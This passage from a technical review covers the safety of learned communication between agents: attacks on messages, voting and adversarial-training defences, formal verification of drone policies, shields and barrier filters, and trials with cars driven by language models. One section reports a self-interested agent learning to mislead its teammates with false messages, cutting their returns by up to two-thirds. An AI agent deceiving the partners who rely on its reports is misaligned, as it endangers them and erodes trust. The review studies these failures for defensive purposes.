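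This may be the wrong code for a road. At a quiet crossing, the most common meaning is "clear" and the signal that takes the least effort is silence, so two carmakers who reasoned this way would both use silence to mean "clear". Their codes would match, but their cars would treat every lost warning as "clear".

Training in larger groups may help too. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) studies agents that communicate by sketching, and finds that agents from separately trained populations understand each other better when the populations are larger. It checks whether signals mean the same thing across populations, not just whether the agents coordinate. This is a better test for safety, since two agents can coordinate by luck or by using what they see.

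### How much harm false messages do

Messages from an unfamiliar partner can mislead an agent by accident. Researchers have also studied messages that are false because the sender has different interests from the receiver or because someone altered them on the way.

Blumenkamp and Prorok, in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained cooperative teams on three grid tasks, then replaced one member with an agent rewarded only for its own results. In two of the tasks, six agents divide up an area to cover, and in the third, 16 agents must reach their own goals without blocking each other. The rest of the team kept its old policy and continued to act on the messages it received. The table gives average returns.

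| Task | Rest of team, newcomer silent | Rest of team, newcomer sending | Newcomer silent | Newcomer sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering an area | 58.6 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Covering one side of a divided area | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
| Reaching goals | 28.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

Sending messages increased the newcomer's return by 112% to 229%. In the third task, the other agents' return fell by about two-thirds. Nobody had told the newcomer to deceive them, but it was rewarded only for its own return, and misleading them raised that return.

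To see what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its first message. The reconstructions were much more accurate for cooperative agents than for the newcomer (0.82 against 0.29 in the first task, where 1 is perfect). When the newcomer was sending, the other agents' internal estimates of which areas the team had covered also became wrong, so its messages did mislead them. The difference in reconstruction accuracy would not be enough to show this, because the newcomer could have been using a different code rather than a false one.

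Two further results limit the danger. The newcomer's messages made no difference when the agents weren't competing. When the team retrained with the newcomer present, the team's return recovered to roughly its old level, and the newcomer's fell below what it had earned when silent. But the newcomer's policy stayed fixed during the retraining, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it adapted too. Cars from rival companies do compete, for example for the right of way at a junction, and a fleet on the road can't retrain after each bad encounter.

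Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, study a strong outside attacker who alters messages. They assume the attacker knows the agents' networks completely and can change what one agent receives at a time, within a size limit. In a large version of Traffic Junction with up to 20 cars, average collisions per episode rose from 0.14 to as many as 22 when the cars shared their raw observations. When the cars used RIAL and sent short learned symbols, collisions rose from 0.16 to at most 0.67.

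This result seems to favour learned discrete messages, but there are other explanations. The size limit was too small for an attacker to turn one valid symbol into another, so the test gives little evidence about attackers who can replace a whole message. The cars using RIAL might also have relied less on messages, which would make them harder to mislead. Standen and colleagues, who tested only agents without defences, also report that some attacks improved team performance, which suggests that the teams were not well trained.

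### Defences and what they assume

For systems with a fixed list of symbols, Standen and colleagues suggest replacing any message that is not on the list with the nearest symbol on it. This removes small alterations, but it assumes that the attacker can't substitute another valid symbol, and it works less well when the symbols are close together.

Encryption protects messages in transit, but an attacker may take over an agent and change its messages before they are sent, as Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) note in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. Their defence therefore assumes nothing about how messages are altered, only that fewer than half of the messages an agent receives at each step are false.

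The method trains the agent to act on a small random selection of k messages. In operation, the agent works out what it would do for every possible selection of k messages, then takes the most common action, or the median if actions are numbers such as speeds. False messages can't change the outcome if a majority of the selections contain none and lead to the same action.

With nine incoming messages, two of them false, there are 36 possible pairs, and 21 of them (58%) are clean, meaning they contain no false message. With selections of three, only 35 of 84 (42%) are clean, and the guarantee no longer holds. If four of the nine messages are false, the selection size k has to be 1. Protecting against more false messages therefore requires basing each decision on fewer messages.

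The method also assumes that honest messages overlap, so that different selections lead to the same decision. The crossing breaks this assumption, because only A can see the pedestrian. Suppose B hears from nine cars, including A, and takes a majority vote over every pair of messages. Only 8 of the 36 pairs include A's warning. In the other 28, B has no information about the pedestrian and falls back on its default action. Where pedestrians are common, B brakes by default, which is safe but makes the message useless. At a quiet crossing, it drives on by 28 votes to 8, because a majority vote treats a true warning from only one car the same way as a false one.

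Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* that learned communication tends to concentrate on a few links. In one system they examined, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the traffic. They train a second network to find and cut the most important links, and retrain the team against it so that the agents learn to spread their communication over more links. This is the opposite of the pruning described earlier, which removes a second report of the same pedestrian as redundant.

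They compared their method with Sun and colleagues' vote and with a filter meant to detect false messages and restore the originals. The table shows the share of episodes in which one system completed its task. All columns but the first include an attacker that had learned to reduce the system's reward.

| Task | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Filter | Vote | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
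| StarCraft | 81.2% | 27.8% | 33.2% | 37.6% | 60.4% |
| Cooperative navigation | 87.4% | 30.1% | 39.8% | 42.4% | 62.7% |
| Traffic Junction | 91.7% | 45.8% | 47.4% | 50.8% | 70.4% |
| Predator-Prey | 88.6% | 37.9% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 66.3% |

Adversarial training did best by a wide margin, and it also slightly improved results without an attack (93.8% instead of 91.7% in Traffic Junction). The team practised with missing messages and was tested on false ones, so having alternatives seems to help against both. But the method comes with no guarantee, since it assumes that attacks in operation will do similar damage to those in training. Nearly 30% of episodes at the junction still fail under attack, which is far from safe. The figures also have no margins of error.

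The vote did much worse despite its guarantee, which covers only the agent's dependence on a minority of false messages. The guarantee would not apply if the attacker altered half or more of the messages, or if honest messages led to different decisions.

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) notes that filters and other extra stages typically add overhead to training and deployment. It proposes replacing neural messages with symbolic ones, which are meant to survive transmission errors and be readable.

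Hu and colleagues added a message checker to Herald. It predicts a teammate's message and compares the prediction with the message that arrives, allowing for the prediction's uncertainty. It then checks whether the message fits those from other teammates, giving less weight to teammates already treated as unreliable. Herald treats a rejected message as lost and replaces it with a prediction.

The researchers tested the checker against three kinds of false message in the corridor scenario, with 90% of genuine messages still missing. The checker restored much of the lost performance, even when false messages were more frequent than in training or came from agents that an attacker had taken over. Old messages passed off as new did the least harm. In the mildest test, partly wrong messages raised the win rate when the checker was off, because about two-thirds of their content was correct and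 the agents were otherwise receiving almost nothing.

However, Hu and colleagues trained a separate checker for each kind of manipulation and used the matching one in each test, so their results apply to a defender who knows what kind of false message to expect. They also report win rates but not how often the checkers reject true messages. On a road, that rate could matter most, because a sudden report of a pedestrian on an empty crossing doesn't fit the history. If a checker rejected the report, it would replace it with the prediction that the crossing is clear.

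## Formal verification and run-time safety checks

A team of agents can pass thousands of simulated tests and still fail in a situation that none of the tests contained. Formal verification is meant to cover every situation. An engineer writes a model of the system and specifies a property it should have, such as "two drones never occupy the same cell". A program then calculates whether the property holds in every case the model allows.

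Where chance plays a part, the usual technique is probabilistic model checking. The model is a Markov chain, which lists the possible states and the probability of moving from each one to each of the others. The program calculates the probability of reaching a bad state, whereas a simulation only estimates it from samples. At the original crossing, if A's bit is wrong one time in twenty, B drives on with someone there in one of every forty approaches. Over ten approaches, the probability that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. An engineer who wants at most 1% would write

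P≤0.01 [◇ B drives on while the crossing is occupied],

where ◇ means "at some point", and the program would report that the property fails.

The answer holds only for the model. If A's real camera is wrong one time in ten, the calculation above is still correct, but the real probability is 40%.

Neural networks are difficult to verify formally. Many are built from units that output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, and a proof may have to cover a great many of them. A team also has far more joint states than a single agent. Five drones on a grid of 400 cells have about 10 trillion combinations of positions, before counting messages. Checking each agent's network separately isn't enough, because two agents could each work perfectly on their own but assign opposite meanings to the same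 message.

### Replacing the networks with decision trees

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, avoid this problem by verifying a simpler imitation of the networks. They test teams of three, five or seven simulated drones, which have up to 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20 by 20 grid. Each drone senses targets within two cells and sends one of 128 learned symbols to teammates within eight cells. In training, the drones earn 10 points per target and 100 for capturing all three, and lose 1 point per collision.

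The method has four steps:

1. Feature extraction. The researchers turn each drone's situation into 50 features that a person can read, such as the distance to the nearest target, the symbols received and the time left.
2. Distillation. For each drone, they record 100,000 decisions by the network and train a decision tree to imitate them. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. These trees ask up to 15 questions in a row and have about 1,800 questions in total.
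3. Translation. A program converts the trees into a Markov chain for PRISM, a widely used model checker. PRISM needs whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is the same thing on a grid. To allow for the tree's mistakes, the modelled drone sometimes takes a random action instead of the tree's.
4. Checking in pairs. A collision involves two drones, so PRISM calculates the collision probability for each pair, and the researchers add the results together.

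The first step strongly affects fidelity, the share of held-out situations in which the tree picks the network's action. Fidelity was 78.2% when the trees used the raw observations, 89.4% with features about positions, 94.7% with features about messages, and 97.9% with all 50 features.

The addition in the last step relies on the union bound:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(collision between i and j), summed over all pairs

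This is always true, because the sum may count a collision more than once but never misses one. Checking drones in pairs replaces one enormous problem with 10 small ones for five drones, or 21 for seven, each with about 160,000 reachable states. The five-drone check took 52 minutes. With three drones, the researchers could also check the whole team at once, which gave 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the sum over pairs.

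But the other drones still affect what each pair does. Farooq and Iqbal represent them by their average behaviour in 1,000 recorded episodes, which they sort into 48 kinds of situation. The union bound is sound, but the probabilities it adds up are estimates.

They report that the five-drone team met 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. They also ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated episodes to see whether some of the results carried over.

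| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep the minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all three within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
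| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The two reported failures are full capture and a property about drones taking different roles. The count of 16 is doubtful because another listed property requires the team to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70%. There are only three targets, and every episode ends by step 200, so this seems to be the same event as full capture, which has a probability of 43.8%. If so, both the full-capture property and this one should have failed.

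### How much the result guarantees about the networks

Farooq and Iqbal prove a bound that links the tree to the network:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε

H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network differ. The reasoning is pessimistic but valid, because the two act identically until their first difference, and anything might happen after it. With a collision probability of 0.003, 200 steps and a 2.1% difference, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the bound under 1%, the tree would have to match the network in 99.9965% of decisions, and the requirement is stricter still because each of the five drones has its own tree.

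Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is useless here and rely on the simulation instead. They write that the differences on the safety properties are all within the 95% confidence intervals, but the three differences, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, all exceed their margins of error of 0.09, 0.26 and 0.29. The tree model and the networks therefore behave slightly differently. The model is more pessimistic than the networks in all three cases, which is reassuring, but nothing in the method ensures this.

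The simulation already estimates the real networks' collision rate directly, at 0.2%. The main advantages of also verifying the tree model are that an engineer can trace which questions in the trees lead to a collision and can recalculate the risk for different starting positions. However, further simulation would be needed to check whether the trees still match the networks from those positions.

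The researchers argue that safety results carry over well because only 7% of the differences between tree and network occur within two cells of another drone. The argument depends on how often drones get that close, which the paper doesn't report. The tree and network differ in 2.1% of all decisions, so if only 1% of decisions happen within two cells of another drone, the two would differ in about 15% of those (7% of 2.1%, divided by 1%).

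One step in the error analysis is wrong. For seven drones, the collision probabilities of the 21 pairs add up to 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points in total, and conclude that this leaves the sum "well below the 1% safety threshold". But 0.41 + 1.68 is 2.09%, more than twice the threshold. Even with five drones (10 pairs), the total is 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%. The 0.08 figure is how far the collision estimate moved when the researchers halved the calibration data, so the true error could be smaller or larger than this supposed worst case.

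### What the collision check leaves out

The 0.3% may have little to do with communication. The 48 kinds of situation that determine how the surrounding drones behave depend on those drones' positions, not on any message. When the researchers added message features, the collision estimate changed by less than 0.03 points. Fidelity counts only matching actions, so it doesn't measure whether the model sends the messages the networks would send.

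Some of the other properties mention messages, but they are weak tests. One requires that a drone change its action at some point after receiving a message. A drone that ignored every message would pass as long as it eventually turned a corner. The blanked-message and swapped-message tests described earlier give much better evidence that a drone uses the messages it receives.

The model also leaves out message loss. In their earlier paper on message codebooks, Farooq and Iqbal report that a similar team kept 85% of its performance when 20% of packets were lost, but they don't report how the losses affected collisions.

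The paper says the verified policies have a 73.8% task success rate, but the networks captured all three targets in only 48.2% of simulated episodes. The two figures should agree, because the reward treats capturing all the targets as mission success. The paper doesn't give another definition of success or explain the gap.

The 1% limit is also hard to trace. Farooq and Iqbal attribute it to a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which they say requires a probability below 1% that drones lose separation. The edition they cite, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), is about pilots' habits and training. The current edition (2022) gives advice on looking out for other aircraft and states that it is not mandatory. Its paragraph on drones tells pilots to stay vigilant and gives no probability. The limit therefore seems to be the researchers' own choice.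 It is loose, since a fleet that flew 100 such missions a day with a 0.3% risk on each would have a collision about every three days.

Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that their estimates are conservative. They acknowledge that the grid is simpler than real flight, that they tested the safety properties with only one communication range, and that the results assume drones start at random positions, not in a cluster. The check can also fail for larger teams even when every pair of drones is safe. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so a risk of 0.03% per pair adds up to 1.35%, which is too high to pass.

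Their main proposal for a stronger guarantee is to replace each estimated probability with a 99% confidence interval and use PRISM to find the worst case within those intervals. They expect intervals 0.03 to 0.05 wide, which would raise the collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%. This looks optimistic, because with the median of 87 samples they report per kind of situation, a 99% interval is about 0.06 wide even for an event that never occurred, and almost 0.3 wide for one that occurred half the time. The method would be a real improvement, but the bound could easily exceed 1%, and the difference between trees and networks would remain.

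A second proposal would include the messages in the proof. Each drone would have to meet a contract, such as sending an "avoid" symbol with a probability of at least 90% whenever another drone is within three cells. This would require first identifying which symbol means "avoid".

### Discrete messages are easier to check

Farooq and Iqbal also applied the method to teams that used CommNet and TarMAC, whose messages are lists of real numbers. PRISM can't handle those, so they sorted the messages into 128 groups and replaced each message with its group number.

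| Messages | Task success | Fidelity | Properties met | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned symbols | 73.8% | 97.9% | 16 of 18 | 52 minutes |
| TarMAC | 71.8% | 86.3% | 14 of 18 | 3 h 12 min |
| CommNet | 70.2% | 84.7% | 13 of 18 | 2 h 48 min |

They suggest that sorting continuous messages into groups loses information. However, trees trained on the original numbers reached only 85.1%, so the grouping can't be the main cause. More likely, the cause is that each question in a decision tree uses a single number, whereas a network can respond to a combination of all 64.

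The result gives engineers who plan to use this kind of verification a good reason to choose discrete messages. It doesn't show that discrete messages are safer, because a tree that matches its network only 85% of the time may fail a property that the network satisfies. Farooq and Iqbal also point out that other verification tools might narrow the gap.

### Shields

Since none of this proves that the networks are safe, Farooq and Iqbal recommend adding checks at run time. A filter sits between the network and the motors and blocks any action that would break a written safety rule. Unlike Sun and colleagues' voting defence, which protects the policy's inputs, the filter checks its outputs, so it can stop a dangerous move whether the cause was a false message, a misread one or a badly trained network.

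A shield removes unsafe actions from an agent's options, or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even a single agent without a shield kept breaking the safety rule throughout training, although it learned to earn a reasonable reward.

In a multi-agent system, whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do. Suppose cars A and B reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each can go or wait, and the only unsafe combination is both going. If each car's shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other car does, both must wait forever. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an abstract version of this example to show how purely local shields can rule out the best safe outcome.

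Their solution is a contract between the agents. For example, if B promises always to wait, A's shield can let A go. Before training, a program checks that a complete set of promises, taken together, keeps the team safe from the start. Training then tries several approved contracts and favours those that earn more reward. In three of their six test environments, no purely local shield could satisfy the safety rule. The agents don't need to exchange messages to agree on who goes first, because the contract fixes the order in advance.

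Shielding agents this way requires a finite model of the environment, a safety rule in formal logic, and enough local information for each agent to work out which actions its guarantee allows. It also requires every agent to use its shield. On a shared bridge, for example, a car from another maker that isn't bound by any guarantee could arrive at any time.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured the effect of missing information. Their robots move around a small grid with obstacles and can't communicate. Each robot's shield tracks every team state that fits what the robot has observed, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. The table shows results on a 4 by 4 grid for robots that picked at random among the permitted moves.

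| Robots | Cells each can see | Shield | Collision | No action known to be safe | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Both shields eliminated collisions, but the cautious one did so mostly by keeping the robots still. The permissive one often could not guarantee that any action was safe when the robots saw little. These runs are counted separately from collisions, but a real robot would still have to act in that situation.

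With three robots, extending their view by one cell reduced these failures from 41.4% to 2.2%. A message from a teammate could supply the same information, but then the shield, which was supposed to remove the dependence on messages, would be only as reliable as the message.

### Control barrier functions

Cars and drones have continuous speeds and positions, so engineers often use a control barrier function instead of a list of permitted actions. This is a safety margin h, such as the distance to the car in front minus a minimum gap, which must never fall below zero. The filter finds the action closest to the one the network chose that satisfies

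h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(now),

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.2, a margin of 10 metres may shrink to 8 in one step, but no further.

In the simple version, the filter can intervene too late for any safe action to exist. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the car in front has stopped, the rule requires no braking until the margin is down to about 7 metres, because a fifth of 7 is 1.4. But a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop from that speed.

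*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) fixes this with a filter that checks, before each action, that all the vehicles could still brake to a standstill afterwards along their routes without touching each other or leaving their lanes. If the previous action passed this check, full braking is still safe, so the filter always has a safe action available. It brakes when it can't find a better action that passes.

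The proof doesn't depend on how the network chooses its actions, so although Xu and colleagues' policies don't exchange learned messages, the guarantee would also cover policies that did. It also holds on unfamiliar roads. Without the filter, policies had between 0.59 and 1.61 collisions per kilometre on a map they hadn't trained on. With the filter, the researchers report no collisions in simulation. In a test based on recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 human-driven vehicles over 115 km, the filtered policies' median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

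However, the filter also needs information, and Xu and colleagues assume that all vehicles cooperate and broadcast their positions, speeds and routes at every step, with no losses or delays. The filter therefore relies on this engineered protocol working well to protect against bad learned messages.

*Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of late position updates on simulated drones. The drones take turns on one radio channel, so the time between updates grows with the size of the swarm and reaches half a second for 100 drones. Swarms of up to 100 drones had no collisions when positions were up to date, but with old positions, collisions began once the time between updates exceeded 125 to 175 milliseconds, or less under more realistic measurement noise.

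A simple formula explains why. The filter keeps drones 0.7 metres apart, and they collide at 0.3 metres, so it can tolerate a position error of 0.4 metres:

oldest tolerable information = 0.4 m ÷ closing speed

At a closing speed of 0.8 metres per second, this is half a second. For two drones flying straight at each other at their top speed of 8 metres per second, it is 25 milliseconds.

Widening the safety margin made collisions more frequent in a bottleneck. Predicting where each neighbour had moved since its last update worked better. A simple prediction from recent motion let the swarm tolerate gaps between updates 1.4 to 1.7 times as long, but when updates were already frequent enough, prediction errors added collisions.

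### A fallback that works without messages

With Xu and colleagues' filter, a vehicle needs to know only its own state and route to brake along that route. Their proof also allows any vehicle to brake at any step, whatever the others do, as long as the others keep following their own filters. So if each vehicle braked whenever an expected broadcast was missing, the safety guarantee should survive the loss, although Xu and colleagues don't test this. This works only for vehicles that have already heard from each other, because a vehicle can't notice a missing broadcast from one it doesn't know about.

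The crossing needs a different fallback because the pedestrian broadcasts nothing. In the toy version B could only drive on or brake, but a real car can also slow down. Suppose the parked lorry hides the crossing until B is 3 metres away. If B brakes at 6 metres per second squared and we ignore its reaction time, it can stop in time from √(2 × 6 × 3) = 6 metres per second, about 22 km/h. A filter that limits B to that speed is safe without any message from A.

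An engineer then has to decide whether A's message may override the limit. If "clear" lets B go faster, a wrong "clear" can kill someone, and the filter no longer protects against it. The safer rule is to let messages make B more cautious but never less cautious. A warning could then make B brake earlier and more gently. But the team no longer saves time at an empty crossing, which was the reason for the message.

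### Harms that the rules don't mention

A filter prevents only the violations its designers specified. Xu and colleagues' rules require minimum gaps of 2 centimetres from lane boundaries and 10 centimetres from other vehicles, but they don't cover pedestrians. A car with only this filter could drive over an occupied crossing without breaking any rule. Designers could add a rule for pedestrians, but the car would still have to detect them.

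The logic that Adalat and colleagues use can express only rules that something bad must never happen, so it can't require that something good eventually happens. Robots that never move satisfy a rule against collisions, and Yang and Yoshida's cautious shield comes close to producing this behavior. For a search-and-rescue team, standing still could be the worst outcome. Braking can also be dangerous, since a car that stops suddenly can be hit from behind by a human driver whom the model doesn't include.

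These filters also restrict only how agents move, not what they send. If A wrongly reports that the crossing is clear, its own filter does not intervene, because A itself has made no unsafe move. Whether the report causes harm depends on who receives it, and a receiver without a filter, such as a person reading a dashboard, has no protection from it.

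## Trials in driving, robot teams and factories

Trials of communicating teams on real hardware differ in which parts were real. Some used real vehicles whose messages may never have left one computer, while others sent messages over real radios but simulated the vehicles. It also matters which part of the communication the agents learned, because engineers can fix the content of messages and let the agents learn only when to ask for one.

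Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) let simulated cars talk to each other in English (*CoopReflect*). Serra-Gómez, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained drones to decide when to ask each other for flight plans (*Learning scalable and efficient communication policies for multi-robot collision avoidance*). Agarwal, Asija and colleagues (2025) trained agents to decide when to request data over a busy wireless network (*Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network*). Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had robots learn their own binary code (*Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*).

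| Trial | What the agents send | What they learned, and how | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | English sentences | What to say and how to respond, by discussing failures | Simulated cars |
| Serra-Gómez and colleagues | Planned flight paths | When and whom to ask, by reinforcement learning | Simulation with up to 24 drones, then two and three real ones |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Vehicle positions and velocities | When to ask, by reinforcement learning | Simulated vehicles on real WiFi radios and recorded mobile networks |
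| Seraj and colleagues | Learned strings of bits | The code and the response to it, by reinforcement learning | Simulation, then a demonstration with three real robots |

### Cars that talk in English

Cui and colleagues built six accident-prone scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. In three of them (overtaking, a red light and a left turn), one road user can see something that another can't. The sender may be a parked truck, whose role is much like that of car A at the crossing. In the other three (overtaking again, merging onto a highway and leaving one), the cars' plans conflict, and they must settle which goes first.

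A language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, drives each car. Every half second of simulated time, it reads a description of what is visible from the car and any messages from nearby cars, then outputs a command, such as "slow down", and a message that the other cars receive at the next step. Software writes the descriptions directly from the simulator's data, so there are no errors in recognizing objects such as pedestrians.

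The agents learn without any change to the model's weights. When an episode fails because of poor cooperation, they hold a debriefing:

1. Each agent reviews a sample of moments from its own log. The sampling favours moments just before a collision. For example, a moment one second before a crash, with another agent present and an action that contributed to the crash, has a weight of 18, compared with 3 for an uneventful moment with another agent present.
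2. One agent proposes a joint strategy, and the others comment in turn.
3. Each agent summarises what it should do in future, and the software adds the summary to its instructions.

Cui and colleagues call this multi-agent reinforcement learning because the agents improve by trial and error and share their logs only between episodes. Unlike in DIAL or RIAL, however, no reward signal adjusts the messages directly, and the words had meanings before training began.

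The table shows the share of cars that collided. The "silent learners" are language models that reflected on their own mistakes in one of two ways and never exchanged messages.

| Scenario | Untrained, silent | Untrained, with messages | Better silent learner | CoopReflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, hidden hazard | 93.3% | 91.1% | 62.0% | 1.1% |
| Red light | 93.3% | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
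| Left turn | 93.3% | 85.6% | 64.4% | 6.7% |
| Overtaking, conflicting plans | 89.9% | 87.8% | 32.8% | 3.3% |
| Highway merge | 100.0% | 67.2% | 15.0% | 6.7% |
| Highway exit | 33.3% | 53.3% | 32.8% | 18.3% |

Sharing a language was not enough for the untrained cars to cooperate. Sometimes their messages left out what the other car needed. Other messages made sense to a human reader, but the receiving car still drove wrongly, a failure that someone reading only the message log could miss. These results come from a small model released in 2024, and preliminary runs with gpt-4o and Llama 3 had similar outcomes. Language models have improved a lot since then, so newer ones might cooperate without a debriefing.

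In the first three scenarios, the messages almost certainly matter, because a car can't learn about a hidden hazard by itself. The last three are harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues tested the debriefed agents only with the channel on, so their results don't separate the effect of the messages from that of the debriefing. If two agents agree in a debriefing that the car already on the highway always goes first, they no longer need to discuss it on the road. At the highway exit, the untrained agents and both kinds of solitary learner collided more often with messages than without.

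The samples are also small. Each figure comes from three separately trained groups with 30 test episodes each, and even zero collisions in 90 independent episodes would be consistent with a true rate of 3.3%. The scenarios are deliberately dangerous, so these figures don't estimate how often such cars would crash in ordinary traffic.

### Ten seconds to decide

The large model took about 10 seconds of real time to decide each half-second of simulated driving, and the simulator paused until it finished. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 139 metres in those 10 seconds. Most of the delay came from the model's step-by-step reasoning.

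To speed up decisions, Cui and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a much smaller language model, to imitate the debriefed agents' decisions in successful episodes. The smaller model skips the reasoning and takes 0.14 to 0.45 seconds, depending mostly on the length of the message. One network handles all six scenarios. It had no collisions in four of them, and collision rates of 10.0% in the overtaking negotiation and 3.3% at the highway exit.

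Some of that safety came from hesitation. In the first overtaking scenario, the small model never crashed, but one car in six ran out of time. If the sender needs 0.45 seconds to write a warning and the receiver needs as long to act on it, a car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 metres before it responds, even with no radio delay. The timing comes from a data-centre graphics processor, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully accounted for delays or for cars that decide at different moments.

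They chose English partly so that human drivers could join in, but no people took part. The longest messages from the small model average 298 bytes, roughly 50 words, which would take about 20 seconds to say aloud, while the simulated cars can send a new message every half second. During the debriefings, the agents moved towards short signals such as "hold" and "go", because the language models had trouble with complicated messages. A driver could use those signals more easily, though "go" is only helpful if the driver knows who should go and for how long it is safe.

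### Shared perception and standard vehicle messages

Cui and colleagues also report results for Coopernaut, which comes from research on shared perception. In shared perception, cars exchange features, lists of numbers that a network extracts from camera or laser data, so that one car can use what another has seen. The network usually learns from labelled examples or an expert's driving. The features are learned and unreadable, but they don't emerge from agents trying out signals for a reward.

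Coopernaut's collision rates in the three hidden-hazard scenarios were 4.5%, 17.7% and 18.1%, all higher than CoopReflect's. This isn't evidence that English works better than shared features, because Coopernaut had to interpret laser scans, whereas the language models received perfect descriptions. Like a learned code, shared features have the drawback that only cars with the same learned representation can use them.

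Connected vehicles exchange standard messages, such as the Basic Safety Message in the United States and the Cooperative Awareness Message in Europe. Engineers designed these protocols, with fixed fields for such things as position, speed and heading, so their use on the road is not evidence of whether a learned code would be safe.

Fixed-format messages, such as "car at this position, moving at this speed", would make a good baseline, but none of the methods in the CoopReflect experiments sends them. In the hidden-hazard scenarios, such a message might be all the receiver needs, and it would take far less than half a second to produce. Without this comparison, the experiments can't show that free-form English helps cars more than a short engineered message would.

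Researchers have also tested reinforcement learning on physical one-tenth-scale cars, which share information about their own states while a control barrier function filters each car's actions. This is a useful test of moving a trained driving policy out of the simulator, but the cars do not have to invent a code. Learned codes for junctions have had simpler tests. For example, *CAV Unsignalised Intersection Crossing with Unreliable Emergent Communication*, by Kontogiorgis and Bouroche, studies noisy and lost messages on a simulated 7 by 7 grid.

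### Drones that learn when to ask

The drones of Serra-Gómez and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, have to reach their goals without hitting one another. A drone can avoid the others more easily if it knows where they intend to fly, but much of that information is useless when they are far apart. The researchers therefore left the flying to a conventional planner and trained a network only to decide which plans to request. Every 0.05 seconds, each drone goes through four steps:

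1. It observes the positions and velocities of all the other drones.
2. The network decides, separately for each of them, whether to request its plan, which lists 20 positions over the next second.
3. For any drone it doesn't ask, it uses the last plan it received, provided that the plan is recent and the other drone is still within 10 centimetres of it. Otherwise it assumes that the other drone will keep its present velocity.
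4. The planner calculates a path for the next second that keeps the drones' centres at least 0.6 metres apart. The drone flies the first step of that path and then starts again.

Reinforcement learning sets the trade-off between requests and collision risk. A drone gains 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 10 for a collision. In a team of 12, it also loses 10/1,100 points (about 0.009) for each request, so asking all 11 others at each of an episode's 100 steps carries the same penalty as one collision. If we ignore the effect on reaching the goal, a request is worth making when it lowers the chance of a collision by more than about 1 in 1,100.

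Collisions were too rare to learn from, because the planner's predictions about the other drones were usually good enough. Serra-Gómez and colleagues therefore withheld the prediction during training whenever a drone didn't request a plan, so its planner ignored the other drone completely. A missing request then quickly led to a crash, and the network could learn the connection. They restored the predictions in operation as an extra layer of safety.

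They also trained teams without this change and tried three different weightings of collisions against requests. With equal weights, the network made almost no requests and the drones often collided. With much more weight on collisions, it requested plans even from drones that weren't moving. The harsher training avoided the need for this tuning and made the network err towards requesting plans too often, which is safer than requesting them too rarely.

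The researchers compared the learned policy with drones that always share plans, drones that never do, and drones that share only within a fixed distance of 4.25 or 8.5 metres. Two drones flying head-on at top speed would close a gap of 8.5 metres in one second. Over 1,000 simulated episodes per scenario, the learned policy's collision rate was within 0.4 percentage points of the more cautious alternatives. The policy made less than 30% of the requests that full sharing required, and less than half of those made under the 4.25-metre rule.

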